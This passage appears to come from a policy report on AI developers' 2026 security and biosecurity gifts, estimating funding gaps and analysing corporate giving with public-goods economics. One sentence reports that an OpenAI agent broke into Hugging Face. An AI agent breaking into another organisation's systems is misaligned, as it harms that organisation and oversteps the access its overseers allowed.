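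VulnCheck comes closest to measuring attacks. Of the 442 published vulnerabilities it found that credit Anthropic, only two were on its list of flaws that attackers have used. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the flaws were not very dangerous. But they may have been dangerous flaws that maintainers fixed before attackers used them, in which case the low number would be a success. The count can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows what attackers would have done if Anthropic had not found the flaws.

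Comparing attacks before and after the programmes would not settle the question either, because attackers also have better models, so attacks could rise even if the programmes work well. A more convincing test would compare similar defenders who received help at different times. For example, Trail of Bits could randomly choose which suitable projects get an engineer first, then compare them with the projects still waiting.

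Attackers exploit so few flaws that such a trial would have to be very large. If they normally exploit 0.45% of flaws, as in VulnCheck's sample, researchers would need about 10,000 flaws in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that the help had halved the rate. That is more flaws than Anthropic's entire ledger contains. Researchers could get an answer much sooner by measuring how long it takes to fix the flaws in each group, and what share of servers on the public internet run the fixed version a month later. Both are much closer to measuring prevented attacks than a count of findings is, though neither measures them directly.

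OpenAI could stagger access for water utilities and local governments in the same way, then compare confirmed break-ins between those with Daybreak and those still waiting. The researchers would need to search equally hard in both groups. Otherwise, those with Daybreak might appear to suffer more break-ins because their new tools detect more of them.

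## How large is the need, and how much of it does the giving cover?

By a rough estimate, the gifts made in 2026 were worth 15% to 73% of what open-source security needs in a year, including the extra work AI has created. For US schools, libraries and water systems the range is 2% to 74%, and nearly all of that is OpenAI's credits. For pandemic preparedness the figure is about 2% at most. Cash alone covers much less in all three areas.

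### Four ways to estimate a funding gap

A funding gap is the difference between what a stated level of defence would cost and what people now spend on it. Analysts usually estimate it by listing the necessary measures, adding up their costs and subtracting current spending. Readers can check the list item by item, but the total depends on how much defence the analysts consider enough, and it leaves out any measure they did not think of. The list also does not show whether each measure is worth the money.

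Grant programmes provide further evidence of need, because they record how much applicants requested and did not receive. Applicants know their own systems, but they lose little by asking for too much, and organisations with nobody to fill in the form are not counted.

One can also estimate the need from the damage that attacks cause and how much of it better defence would avert. Surnow's *Who Pays?*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, collects the costs of well-known incidents. After a data breach, the credit firm Equifax faced $221.5 million in short-term costs, $575 million to $700 million in settlements, and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. More than half of that total is spending on defence. Equifax would have had to pay for much of that work even if it had acted earlier, so counting it as a loss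 exaggerates what it could have saved.

National totals are harder still to interpret. Americans reported more than $20 billion in losses from cyber-enabled fraud in 2025, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Last Mile Cybersecurity*, but much of this comes from scams that no software patch would stop. The UK government's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* draws on a business survey and a KPMG database of about 1,500 data points. That is little data for estimating losses across a whole economy, especially as companies have reasons not to disclose attacks. Financial totals also leave out harm such as a cancelled operation.

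The ideal way to measure the need would be to find the level of spending at which another dollar of defence prevents a dollar of loss. For example, *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, assumes that a vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, that an exploited one causes $4.8 million of damage, and that attackers exploit about 0.5% of vulnerabilities. On these assumptions, the average fix prevents $24,000 of expected damage, eight times its cost. A defender who could rank vulnerabilities by risk should keep fixing them until the next one's chance of being exploited fell to about 1 in 1,600, where the expected damage equals the $3,000 cost of the fix.

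If AI halves the cost of a fix, flaws with a 1 in 3,200 chance become worth fixing too. If it also makes attacks more likely, more flaws will pass that threshold. Together, these changes would increase the number of worthwhile repairs, but total spending could rise or fall because each repair would be cheaper. To use this method for a whole country, researchers would need to know how fast losses fall as spending rises. The missing trials of the developers' programmes would have to measure this.

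### Open-source software before the AI surge

The best-known costing for open source dates from May 2022. After the Log4j scare, OpenSSF and its parent body published a ten-part plan that would cost about $150 million over two years, according to the Linux Foundation (2022). The largest ambitions included:

- outside reviews of up to 200 of the most critical components every year, with any necessary repairs
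- a public risk rating for the 10,000 most important components
- a team of experts to help projects during emergencies
- replacing code written in languages that allow memory errors

Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged just over $30 million, a fifth of the plan's cost. The plan added to work that OpenSSF's members were already funding. In an informal poll, they reported spending more than $110 million on open-source security and employing nearly 100 full-time staff to work on it.

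Much of the plan's cost would continue after the two years. Security Boulevard's *OpenSSF Seeks $150M+ to Address Open Source Software Security* (2022) puts the cost of training developers at $4.5 million in the first year and $3.45 million in each later year. If the other parts of the plan followed the same pattern, each later year would cost about three-quarters as much as the first.

The planned money mostly didn't come through the foundations. In 2025, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF's technical council together awarded about $6.5 million, less than a tenth of the $75 million a year in the plan. Companies may have done some of the work themselves, so this gap may overstate how much went undone. But the shortage was already severe before AI models began finding flaws in large numbers.

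The Great Refactor, a proposal from the Institute for Progress, addresses one part of the problem, memory errors in C and C++ programs. These errors, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of a computer's memory, cause around 70% of the vulnerabilities in such programs. Rust, a newer language, blocks most of these errors before the program runs. The proposed nonprofit would use AI to rewrite 100 million lines of critical open-source code in Rust by 2030. It would cost $100 million over five years, or a dollar per line, with about 70% going to expert staff. AI can do most of the translation, but people still have to check that the new code behaves like the old.

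The think tank estimated savings of about $2 billion. Its assumptions imply that each prevented flaw saves $27,000 in repairs and expected damage, so the project would have to prevent about 74,000 flaws. That looks optimistic, because it is nearly twice the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found in open-source software by November 2026, not all of which were memory errors. But the project would break even at about 3,700 flaws, so it could be a good investment even if the estimate is many times too high.

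The estimate leaves out what users would pay to adopt the rewritten programs. The Institute for Progress accepts that organisations are slow to install new software, even when it is safer, and that some maintainers don't know Rust. But coding models have improved greatly since August 2025, which should make the translation itself cheaper.

### What AI adds to the cost

No published estimate appears to isolate the full cost that AI adds to cyber defence. *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026) provides the nearest 2026 figure. It asks Congress for a one-time $500 million programme of matching credits to help pay for AI models to find and reduce vulnerabilities in critical or widely used systems. It justifies the amount by citing cyberattack losses of tens of billions of dollars a year, rather than by counting the systems.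 OpenAI's pledge alone, valued at list price, is twice as large as the proposed programme.

Part of the difficulty is that AI mostly makes old problems urgent. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD existed long before any model could find it. eWeek's *'Patch Wave' Warning* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned of a "patch wave", in which AI exposes decades of hidden flaws and organisations have to install a flood of updates at once. Repairing this backlog is a one-time cost that society had put off for years and, because of AI, now has to pay sooner.

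*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that many organisations with weak security spent little on it because they assumed attackers would not bother with them. AI makes that assumption much less safe by reducing the effort each attack takes. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Sewer Systems Are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks* points out that a human attacker would rarely spend days breaking into a water plant that serves a few thousand people, but an AI agent can repeat the task across many plants.

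Other costs will recur every year. According to Surnow, the average time attackers took to turn a published vulnerability into a working attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days by 2026. Defenders therefore need people or automated systems that can install fixes almost immediately, all year round. Zorz notes that an application built from many open-source components is especially slow to repair, because the components must be fixed and re-released one after another. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that weak organisations will have to fix flaws faster than today's best defenders do.

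Figures from Anthropic's scans and the GitHub pilot allow a rough estimate of the cost of clearing the backlog in open source. By November, people had not yet reviewed 31,590 of the possible flaws Anthropic's models had found. The share that are real could be as low as 24%, the rate among the reports curl has judged, or as high as 94%, the rate among those Anthropic's reviewers checked. Adding the confirmed flaws that still need fixes gives about 13,000 to 35,000 repairs. At $3,000 per repair, and $100 to $700 to check each unreviewed finding, clearing the backlog would cost $42 million to $128 million.

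The true cost could be lower, because some findings are duplicates or not worth fixing. It could also be higher, because other companies' models find flaws too and Anthropic has not scanned everything.

An estimate of the yearly cost can start from OpenSSL, which now receives about 61 more security messages a month than it used to. If each takes four hours, handling them would take one and a half full-time engineers, or about $300,000 a year at $200,000 per engineer. The same help for 200 critical projects would cost $60 million a year. That is probably near the top of the plausible range, since few projects are as prominent as OpenSSL.

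| Open-source need | One-time | Yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Older underinvestment | $100M to rewrite critical code, over five years | About $75M for the 2022 plan |
| Added or brought forward by AI | $42M–128M for the backlog from Anthropic's scans | Up to $60M for extra triage |

The 2022 plan already includes some rewriting, so adding the $100 million would count part of that work twice. Without the $100 million, the first-year need is between $177 million and $263 million. Later years would cost less if maintainers cleared the backlog.

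### Schools, local government and water

The clearest record of unmet demand comes from US schools and libraries. In late 2024 the Federal Communications Commission invited them to apply for a three-year cybersecurity pilot worth up to $200 million. It received 2,734 applications requesting $3.7 billion, according to K-12 Dive. The pilot covered about 5% of that amount. The remaining $3.5 billion comes to nearly $1.2 billion a year.

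Some of those requests were probably inflated. The average application asked for $1.35 million. The commission chose 707 participants, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairwoman Rosenworcel Announces Participants in Schools and Libraries Cybersecurity Pilot Program*, so the budget allows an average of about $283,000 each. If every applicant could have managed with that amount, the gap was only about $190 million a year. For the schools that applied, the real need is probably between these figures, but most US school districts did not apply.

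State and local governments have a dedicated federal grant programme, but its size shows only how much Congress was willing to spend. Granted AI's *AI Grants for Cybersecurity Research* reports that the programme made $91.7 million available in the 2025 budget year, with another $12.1 million for tribal governments. Split equally among the 50 states, the $91.7 million would give each less than $2 million for all its cities, counties and agencies. Anthropic has offered up to $15 million in credits, which would add about 14% to the two grants combined if governments used all the credits and valued them at list price.

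CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* predicts that defending water systems and other utilities against AI-enabled attacks will "be expensive and require some bespoke solutions", but it does not estimate the cost. Many utilities run old control systems, so a patch that works at one plant may not work at another.

The US has roughly 50,000 community water systems. If each needed 200 hours of skilled security work a year, at $100 an hour, the work would cost $1 billion a year. A tiny system could manage with less, especially if it shared an engineer with its neighbours, while a big city would need several full-time staff. This estimate leaves out new equipment, which could cost far more than the labour.

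Together, schools, libraries and water systems would then need about $1.2 billion to $2.2 billion a year. Hospitals, power companies and most of local government would add to this. Hospitals may be especially expensive to protect, because they have to secure medical devices as well as office computers, and can't easily stop treating patients to install an update.

Most of this need is older than AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* describes many operators of essential services as "cyber-poor", meaning they lack incentives, information or resources. It describes AI as accelerating an existing threat. The school applications mostly reflect ordinary security needs that existed before Mythos Preview. There is no reliable way to tell how much of the water figure is due to AI.

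The need may shrink as small organisations move their data to large cloud providers. CSIS notes that this gives them some of the same protection as big companies. The move does more to protect a school's email than a water plant's pumps.

### Biological defence

The most thorough costing is for pandemic preparedness, in WHO and the World Bank's *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness and Response (PPR) architecture, financing needs, gaps* (2022). The two organisations adapted earlier estimates of what countries would need to reach a standard level of readiness, then checked them against national plans. They put the total at $31.1 billion a year, with $26.4 billion for low- and middle-income countries and the rest for regional and global work. Disease surveillance was the largest national item, at $12.2 billion.

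They then estimated how much governments and existing donors would pay, leaving at least $10.5 billion a year to come from new international funding. Of this, $7 billion was for poorer countries' own systems and $3.5 billion for regional and global work. The result is sensitive to its assumptions. Few countries track their preparedness spending, so they assumed it made up 1% to 3% of government health budgets. Other estimates of the total need range from $1.6 billion to $43 billion a year, depending on what they include.

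Nearly all the cost recurs. Kenya's plan needed 2 cents per person in capital spending and $4.35 per person every year after that, mainly because preparedness requires permanent staff. A one-time gift to build a laboratory doesn't cover the yearly cost of running it.

More recent estimates are similar or higher. The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) estimates a need for $10 billion to $15 billion a year in extra international funding, and the National Academy of Medicine's *Closing the Deal* (2025) recommends at least $15 billion. These figures cover pandemics of every origin, so the increase since 2022 doesn't measure the danger from AI. Falling foreign aid is a more obvious reason for concern. By July 2023, donors had pledged $2 billion to the Pandemic Fund, an international fund for preparedness, which is less than a fifth of one year's gap (WHO, 2023).

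These international totals are of little use for estimating the need in rich countries, which are expected to pay for themselves. The National Academy of Medicine recommends that every country spend 0.1% to 0.2% of its economic output on preparedness. For the US, with an economy of roughly $30 trillion, that means $30 billion to $60 billion a year. If the US spends at the average rate for high-income countries in the 2022 analysis, it already spends $12 billion to $36 billion a year. The gap could therefore be anywhere from zero to $48 billion a year, which is too wide a range to calculate a useful ratio.

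### How much the gifts cover

The table compares these needs with the value of gifts made in 2026, adjusted for unused credits and for what credits are worth to recipients. The low ratio divides the smallest value of the gifts by the largest need, and the high ratio divides the largest value by the smallest need.

| Area | Need for one year | Adjusted gifts | Low ratio | High ratio | Cash alone |
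|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open source, 2022 plan only | $75M | $40M–129M | 53% | 172% | 19–21% |
| Open source, with AI's extra work | $177M–263M | $40M–129M | 15% | 73% | 6–9% |
| US schools, libraries and water systems | $1.2bn–2.2bn | $52M–884M | 2% | 74% | None known |
| Pandemic preparedness, international gap | $10.5bn–15bn | $26M–226M | 0.2% | 2% | Under 0.001% |

Credits can't pay for the 2022 plan's outside reviewers or emergency team, so even the 172% figure doesn't mean the plan is fully funded. The cash column is therefore a better guide to whether maintainers can keep up. Glasswing's members could also use their credits on their own commercial code, so some of the help counted in the open-source rows went elsewhere.

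The ratio for schools and water systems overstates how much of their need is covered, for a different reason. OpenAI also offers its credits to power companies, banks, nonprofits and other defenders, whose needs are not in the total. The open-source rows understate coverage, because maintainers can apply for Daybreak too, but its value is counted only under schools and water systems.

For biology, almost all the gifts are credits and compute for the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab's work could benefit other countries, but it won't pay for nurses or laboratories in Kenya. The $3.5 billion gap in regional and global work may be a fairer comparison, and the lab's credits would cover 0.7% to 6.5% of it. If the lab spreads them over five years, the yearly share will be a fifth of that. The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million grant to SecureBio, which the table leaves out, would cover another 0.5%,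 all in cash.

All these ratios are based on one unusually generous year. OpenAI has not promised to renew its $1 billion, but schools and water systems will still have most of the same costs in 2028.

### Three ways to count OpenAI's billion

The apparent coverage of public bodies depends mostly on how one counts Daybreak. The next table uses announced sums for everything else and assumes defenders use every Daybreak credit. "At cost" means valuing those credits at OpenAI's cost of revenue in early 2026, about 61 cents per dollar.

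| Treatment of the $1bn | All developers' announced gifts since 2023 | Share of the yearly need of schools, libraries and water systems |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $1.45bn | 47–85% |
| At cost | $1.06bn | 29–53% |
| Not counted | $0.45bn | About 1% |

Valuing the credits at list price is relevant if utilities would otherwise have bought the access, but few would have. Valuing them at cost measures how much OpenAI is giving up, but not how much need the credits meet.

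Leaving the credits out makes sense when the need is for staff. Better models may soon do a good deal of the 200 hours of work at each plant, and if they could do most of it, the estimate for water systems would be far too harsh. For now, somebody still has to approve a change to a pump's controls and be there if it fails, so the most reasonable figure for Daybreak is probably well below its cost.

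### Giving as a share of revenue

The gifts are also small next to the developers' revenue, with the possible exception of Daybreak. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost $17 billion, an annual rate of $67.8 billion. OpenAI's latest known quarterly figure, $5.7 billion, is from the start of the year, and its revenue has probably grown since. The table assumes that the two companies split their joint gifts equally with the other donors.

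| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, at a yearly rate | $67.8bn | $22.8bn |
| Gifts announced in 2026 | $286M, or 0.4% of revenue | $1.14bn, or 5% |
| Adjusted value | $40M–232M, or 0.06–0.3% | $68M–995M, or 0.3–4.4% |
| Cash for open-source foundations | $5.5M, or 0.008% | $2.5M, or 0.01% |

OpenAI looks much more generous than Anthropic if defenders use most of the $1 billion, but much of that difference disappears if they use only a little. Anthropic gave $5.5 million in cash, probably more than twice as much as OpenAI, but it took in that much revenue about every 43 minutes in the third quarter.

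Capital spending is a less natural comparison for these two companies, because they rent much of their computing. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Its announced gifts for all of 2026 equal 0.7% of a year's spending at that rate. Google and Microsoft build their own data centres, and each now invests more than $100 billion a year. Each probably contributed $2.5 million to the March gift to open-source security, which is at most 0.0025% of that annual investment. Both also give free services and staff time that have no published price.

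Some of the gaps are small compared with Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue. Meeting the whole first-year need in open source with cash would cost $177 million to $263 million, or 0.2% to 0.3% of that revenue. Meeting the public bodies' need would take 1.3% to 2.4%. Closing the international gap in pandemic preparedness would take at least 11.6% every year, and both companies still spend heavily to grow.

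## How much should we expect companies to give?

Economists usually explain why companies give less to defence than they could easily afford by noting that a company gets only part of the benefit, so it stops giving long before the next dollar stops being worthwhile for society. In a simple version of the model, a developer that captures a tenth of the benefit pays for a hundredth of the defence society should buy. Companies may give more when giving also wins customers or helps prevent a law, and these motives fit the record better than the simple model.

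### The standard model

Economists usually start from a model that Bergstrom, Blume and Varian set out in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). Each potential giver divides its income between its own purposes and gifts to a public good. It cares about the total amount of the good, not who pays, and it takes everyone else's gifts as fixed when it chooses its own. In equilibrium, no giver wants to change its gift after seeing the others. The total is normally too low, because each giver ignores the benefit to everyone else.

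The model was written for individuals, but it carries over to companies. *Retailing public goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2007) studies profit-maximising firms that provide public goods as part of their "corporate social responsibility". It finds that they provide the same level of public goods as the older models of private giving predict.

A worked example shows how large the shortfall can be. Let G be yearly spending on defence, in millions of dollars. Suppose this spending is worth 2A√G to society, also in millions, where A measures how valuable defence is. The square root means that each extra dollar does less good than the one before. An extra dollar is worth A/√G, so society should keep spending until that value falls to one dollar, which happens when G = A².

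Suppose a developer captures a share s of the benefit, perhaps because it runs the same software or would be blamed for attacks made with its models. An extra dollar of defence is then worth only sA/√G to it. It stops spending when that value equals 1, so G = s²A².

If A is 10, the best level of spending is $100 million, which produces benefits of $200 million. A developer with a 10% share of the benefits gives $1 million, which produces benefits of $20 million, including $2 million for the developer. Giving a second million would produce another $8.3 million in benefits, but the developer would get only $830,000 of that, so it gives no more than the first million.

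Other developers don't fill the gap. Suppose five developers have shares of 10%, 8%, 5%, 3% and 2%. After the first has given its $1 million, another dollar would be worth 80 cents to the second developer and less to the other three, so none of these four gives anything. If the five acted as one company with a 28% share, they would give $7.84 million, which is nearly eight times as much but still less than 8% of the best level.

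The 1% figure depends on the square-root formula. If the value of extra defence fell faster, in proportion to 1/G, the developer would fund 10% of the best level. If it fell more slowly, the developer could fund much less than 1%. But the shortfall can be large without an unusual formula. By the Institute for Progress's figures, the average software fix prevents damage worth eight times its cost. A company paying for the fix alone would gain only if it bore more than an eighth of that damage, and few companies bear that much of the damage from a flaw in software used worldwide.

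Cheap credits don't close the gap either. Suppose a developer can supply a dollar's worth of defence for 50 cents. It now gives four times as much defence, worth $4 million. But the best level also rises fourfold, to $400 million, because society should buy more defence when it gets cheaper. If a dollar's worth of defence costs c, the developer funds s²A²/c² and the best level is A²/c², so the ratio is s², or 1%, whatever the value of c.

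Credits may not be cheap for developers to give. Based on the earlier estimates of what credits cost to supply and what they are worth to recipients, providing a dollar's worth of help through credits costs a developer between 17 cents and $1.22. At the top of that range, giving cash would cost the developer less.

The simple model fits the timing of developers' promises reasonably well. In the model, doubling A makes a self-interested developer's gift four times as large, and a tenfold rise makes it a hundred times as large. Developers' promises grew from $1 million in 2023 to more than $1 billion in 2026, as AI models became much better at finding and exploiting flaws. This growth could be a response to greater danger, without any change in how much developers care about other people.

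The model is much worse at predicting who gives. In the example, only the developer with the largest share gives anything. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found similarly that as the economy grows, the model's fraction of people who give to charity shrinks towards zero. Andreoni concluded that the model was missing something, since real charities have many donors. Open-source security has many donors too. Five corporate groups joined the $12.5 million gift of March 2026, and Sentry, a far smaller company, spends $1 million a year on open source. Equal shares of the benefit could explain why several giants gave at once, because the model then fixes only their total and not how they split it, but equal shares could not explain why Sentry gives.

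### Gifts that pay the giver back

One way to repair the model is to assume that donors care about their own gifts as well as the total. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, called the pleasure of giving a "warm glow" and said that guilt, sympathy and social pressure could have the same effect. A company's founders and staff can have these feelings, even though the company itself cannot. Skilled engineers may also prefer to work for a firm that helps volunteers.

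A gift can also bring the giver something more tangible. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, modelled a purchase that produces a private benefit for the buyer and a public benefit for everyone. The buyer is willing to pay up to the combined value of both benefits to itself. When a developer gives away credits, the public benefit is safer software, and the private benefit could be future customers, a better reputation, or information about how its models perform on real systems. Glasswing's partners, for example, agreed to share what they learned as far as they could.

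All these returns change the worked example in the same way. If each dollar given brings back r dollars in sales, reputation or satisfaction, the developer gives until sA/√G = 1 − r. A developer with a 10% share that gets half its money back funds 4% of the best level, compared with 1% if it gets nothing back. When r reaches 0.9 it funds the best level, and above that it funds too much. *Selling to Socially Responsible Consumers* (Bagnoli and Watts, 2003) reached a similar conclusion about firms that attract customers by tying a public good to their sales. Such firms often provide too little of it, but under some conditions competition makes them provide too much.

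Credits earn these returns much more readily than cash does. Suppose Anthropic gives each recipient $100,000 in credits, and one in five then becomes a customer who spends $100,000 a year for two years. After subtracting the cost of computing, the average gift would earn back $16,800, or 29% of what it cost to supply. Anthropic would then fund about 2% of the best level. If 62% of recipients became customers like this, Anthropic would fund the full amount, though only in credits.

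The same arithmetic biases developers towards giving credits instead of cash. A developer that recovers 29% of the cost of credits and nothing from cash will give credits unless it thinks a dollar of cash does at least 41% more good than a dollar of credits. A maintainer who needs paid help with triage may therefore get free use of a model instead.

Less than 2% of what developers have announced is cash, which closely fits this prediction. But a more innocent explanation is that developers already have models and computers, and lending spare machines costs them little when demand is low. Both explanations predict gifts of credits, so we can't use the share of cash to distinguish between them.

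The choice of recipients gives slightly better evidence. A company that wanted only sales would favour utilities, banks and governments, which have budgets, over volunteers. OpenAI gives priority to the first three but also includes open-source maintainers, and Anthropic scans volunteer projects for free. Few of these volunteers will become large customers. The developers could still be giving to improve their reputations or to protect software they depend on. A stronger test would be whether a developer pays for defenders to use a competitor's model when that model suits them better. None of the programmes described so far clearly does this, although the compute that OpenAI has promised the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab might allow it.

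Private returns also change how companies respond to each other's giving. In the standard model, a developer gives less when others give more, because their gifts have already met part of the need. Cornes and Sandler showed that the opposite can happen if the private and public benefits are complements, meaning that more of one makes the giver value the other more. For example, a reputation for helping defenders may be worth more once the press and officials are paying attention to defence, and a rival's large gift helps attract that attention.

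OpenAI's $1 billion pledge in September 2026 came five months after Anthropic promised up to $100 million. Under the standard model, Anthropic's promise should have made OpenAI's smaller, so the sequence looks more like rivalry. But during those months AI models also became more dangerous, and OpenAI came under scrutiny after one of its agents broke into Hugging Face. Either change could have led to a large pledge even if Anthropic had promised nothing.

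### When defence depends on the weakest member

The worked example adds up everyone's spending, which assumes that a dollar does the same good wherever it is spent. That assumption is wrong for some kinds of defence. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a low-lying island where each resident builds a section of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest section, so the height of the others makes no difference. Hal Varian applied the idea to computer security in 2004.

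Suppose ten organisations share a network, and nine score 8 out of 10 for security while one scores 2. If an attacker who gets into the weakest one can reach all the others, the whole network's score is effectively 2. Spending another $1 million on the nine would achieve nothing, while spending it on the tenth would protect everyone.

Free-riding takes a different form when a group's security depends on its weakest member, because no member can rely on others to make up for its own neglect. Members have good reason to keep up with the others, but no reason to do more than the weakest member does. In Varian's analysis, the member with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of effort in this case, whereas the member with the most to gain sets it when efforts add up. Strong members may then serve their own interests best by paying for the weak member's defence.

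Hirshleifer also described the opposite case, in which only the best effort counts. The steps in repairing software include something close to all three:

- Finding a flaw depends on the best effort. One good report is enough, and a second finder adds only a duplicate.
- Triage depends on total effort, since each hour of skilled work clears more of the queue.
- Installing the fix often depends on the weakest link, because one server without the update can let an attacker into a whole network.

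Developers have mostly paid for discovery, where additional funders add the least. They would do more good by agreeing on which programs each of them will scan, or by spending part of the money on the later steps.

The companies' record on choosing recipients is mixed. OpenAI's September programme is for defenders with few resources, who should get the funding under the weakest-link model. Ten of Glasswing's 11 launch partners were large companies. That choice makes more sense if the aim was to protect the most widely used software, since a flaw in a popular browser or operating system exposes everyone who runs it, but the aim could also have been to please important customers.

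The model also predicts that self-interested companies will strengthen the weak links they depend on. AI developers build their products on open-source software, and most of the cash they are known to have given for cyber defence went to open-source foundations. No cash is known to have gone to schools, libraries or water systems. A developer loses little if an attacker shuts down a small town's water plant, unless the attacker used the developer's model. Convenience could also explain the pattern, because a foundation can easily accept a cheque and hire people for many projects at once, whereas a donor would have to deal with thousands of utilities separately.

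A weak defender doesn't always endanger the others. If two water plants share no network or supplier, a break-in at one leaves the other as safe as before. In such cases, everyone's total spending and the large shortfall in the worked example are better guides.

### Does public money drive out private gifts?

If companies give too little, a government can pay for some of the defence itself. Companies may then give less, which economists call crowding out. The theory begins with *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983), which proves that moving income from one giver to another leaves the total amount of a public good unchanged, even if the two have very different tastes.

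In the proof, how much each giver spends on itself depends only on prices and the total amount of the public good. Adding up all the givers' budgets therefore gives an equation with total income and total provision but no individual incomes. Total income thus determines total provision, and a giver who loses $1 to another giver cuts its gift by exactly $1.

Taxes can work the same way. Suppose company X gives $6 million to a security foundation and company Y gives $4 million. The government then taxes each company $2 million and passes the $4 million on to the foundation. If each company cuts its gift by the amount of its tax, X gives $4 million and Y gives $2 million. The foundation still receives $10 million, with $4 million of it now coming through the government.

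This result holds only under certain conditions, and Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review how it fails without them. One condition is that nobody stops giving. If the government takes $8 million from each company instead, both cut their gifts to zero, but the foundation gets $16 million. Another condition is that the tax falls only on companies that already give. Taxing companies that gave nothing raises the total, because they have no gift to cut.

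Warr's proof also covers only one public good and does not extend directly to several. AI developers can choose between software security, water systems and vaccines, so a tax that pays for one could change what they give to another. The result is weaker still if companies value their own gifts, an effect called warm glow. A tax is then a poor substitute for giving, so Andreoni's 1990 model predicts that crowding out will be incomplete. Bernheim (1986) argued that assuming donors care only about the total given leads to implausible conclusions.

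Even complete crowding out would do little harm where private gifts are small. In the worked example, the developer gives $1 million, so a public programme can displace at most that amount. A government that spent $100 million would still raise total defence spending by at least $99 million.

The evidence comes mostly from ordinary charities, and it is hard to interpret because the same event can affect both government and private funding. After an earthquake, for example, governments and private donors both give more to the Red Cross, which hides any crowding out. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) summarises the studies that try to deal with this problem.

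| Study | Data | Change in private giving |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, 1998 | US non-profits | Falls by about 50 cents per dollar of public money |
| Andreoni and Payne, 2011 | More than 8,000 US charities | Falls by about 75 cents |
| Andreoni and Payne, 2011 | More than 13,000 Canadian charities | Falls by nearly a dollar |
| Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014 | More than 5,000 UK lottery grant applications | Some signs of a rise, strongest for small charities |

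Charities did less fundraising once they had a grant, which accounted for 70% of the fall in donations in the US study and 64% in the Canadian one. Canadians who gave directly, without attending a fundraising event, gave more after the grant, perhaps because they took it as a sign that the charity was good.

The UK study has the best design of the four. A panel of citizens scored each application and then met to choose the winners, so some charities won while others with similar scores lost. The researchers compared how the two groups' incomes changed. The grants added to the winners' total income, and the benefit lasted well beyond the year of the award.

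The literature does not support one number. A meta-analysis, *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), found that private giving falls by an average of 64 cents per dollar of government support in experiments but rises by 6 cents in non-experimental data. About two-thirds of the estimates were negative. Experiments make it easier to identify the cause, but they usually involve small sums and students or volunteers rather than established charities. In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking compared four theories of the relationship and found that none explained the spread of results.

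The finding about fundraising is probably the most useful one for open-source foundations. If a foundation gets a large public grant and stops approaching companies, its private income may fall even though donors are as willing to give as before. A government could avoid much of this loss by paying for a fundraiser, or by making part of the grant depend on new donations.

The developers' record includes a few relevant cases, but none really tests whether companies give more when governments give less. Anthropic gave to the Python Software Foundation soon after the foundation withdrew from a government grant of the same size, which looks like company money replacing government money. In 2025, by contrast, the US government and the technology companies cut their support for fact-checkers at about the same time, and politics may have driven both cuts.

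### Giving to forestall a law

A company may also give to avoid regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that restrain themselves so that the public will not press for regulation. Because political campaigning takes time and money, a firm can offer less than a law would require, as long as the difference isn't worth campaigning for.

Suppose a law would make AI developers provide the public with defence worth $50 million a year, and campaigning for it would cost supporters $20 million, leaving them a net gain of $30 million. If the developers voluntarily provide defence worth slightly more than $30 million, the law would add less than $20 million, so the campaign is no longer worth its cost. Supporters are no worse off than if they had campaigned and won, and the developers pay less than under the law. Maxwell and colleagues worked out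 more generally when this kind of self-regulation leaves everybody at least as well off.

Developers can give less as the threat of a law weakens. If voters lose interest and the cost of a successful campaign rises to $45 million, a gift worth just over $5 million is enough. At $50 million, the developers don't need to give anything. A law would remain in force after the public lost interest, but a company can let a gift lapse, so people who accept one year's gift in place of a permanent law may make a bad bargain.

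Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation leads US firms to release less toxic chemical waste. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat, and found that firms cut their releases more as it increased. The evidence is indirect, since people who join such groups may also put pressure on firms as customers and neighbours. However, *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) points out that firms often join voluntary programmes when no strong threat exists.

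AI developers have often given when politicians were paying attention. The AI Safety Fund followed a pledge to the White House in 2023, the election fund followed the Munich accord, and IBM's chief executive described government pressure on the private sector in 2026. The timing of withdrawals also fits this pattern. The accord's commitments expired at the end of 2024, and in 2025 Google and Meta cut back their support for fact-checkers, whom some US politicians had come to regard as biased. If companies give to please potential regulators, we should also expect them to stop when those regulators start to disapprove of what they fund.

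Still, political attention and danger tend to rise together. Legislators became interested in election deepfakes for the same reason a well-meaning company would have, and in 2026 both had cause to worry about cyberattacks. Researchers could separate a company's political motives from its concern about the danger by finding places where political attention or danger changed without the other. OpenAI's offer to Ukraine is one small example. The need there is great, but Ukraine is unlikely to pass rules that would trouble OpenAI, so the company probably had another motive, such as reputation or concern for the defenders. A more systematic test would compare company giving across US states with similar water systems, only some of which were considering AI laws.

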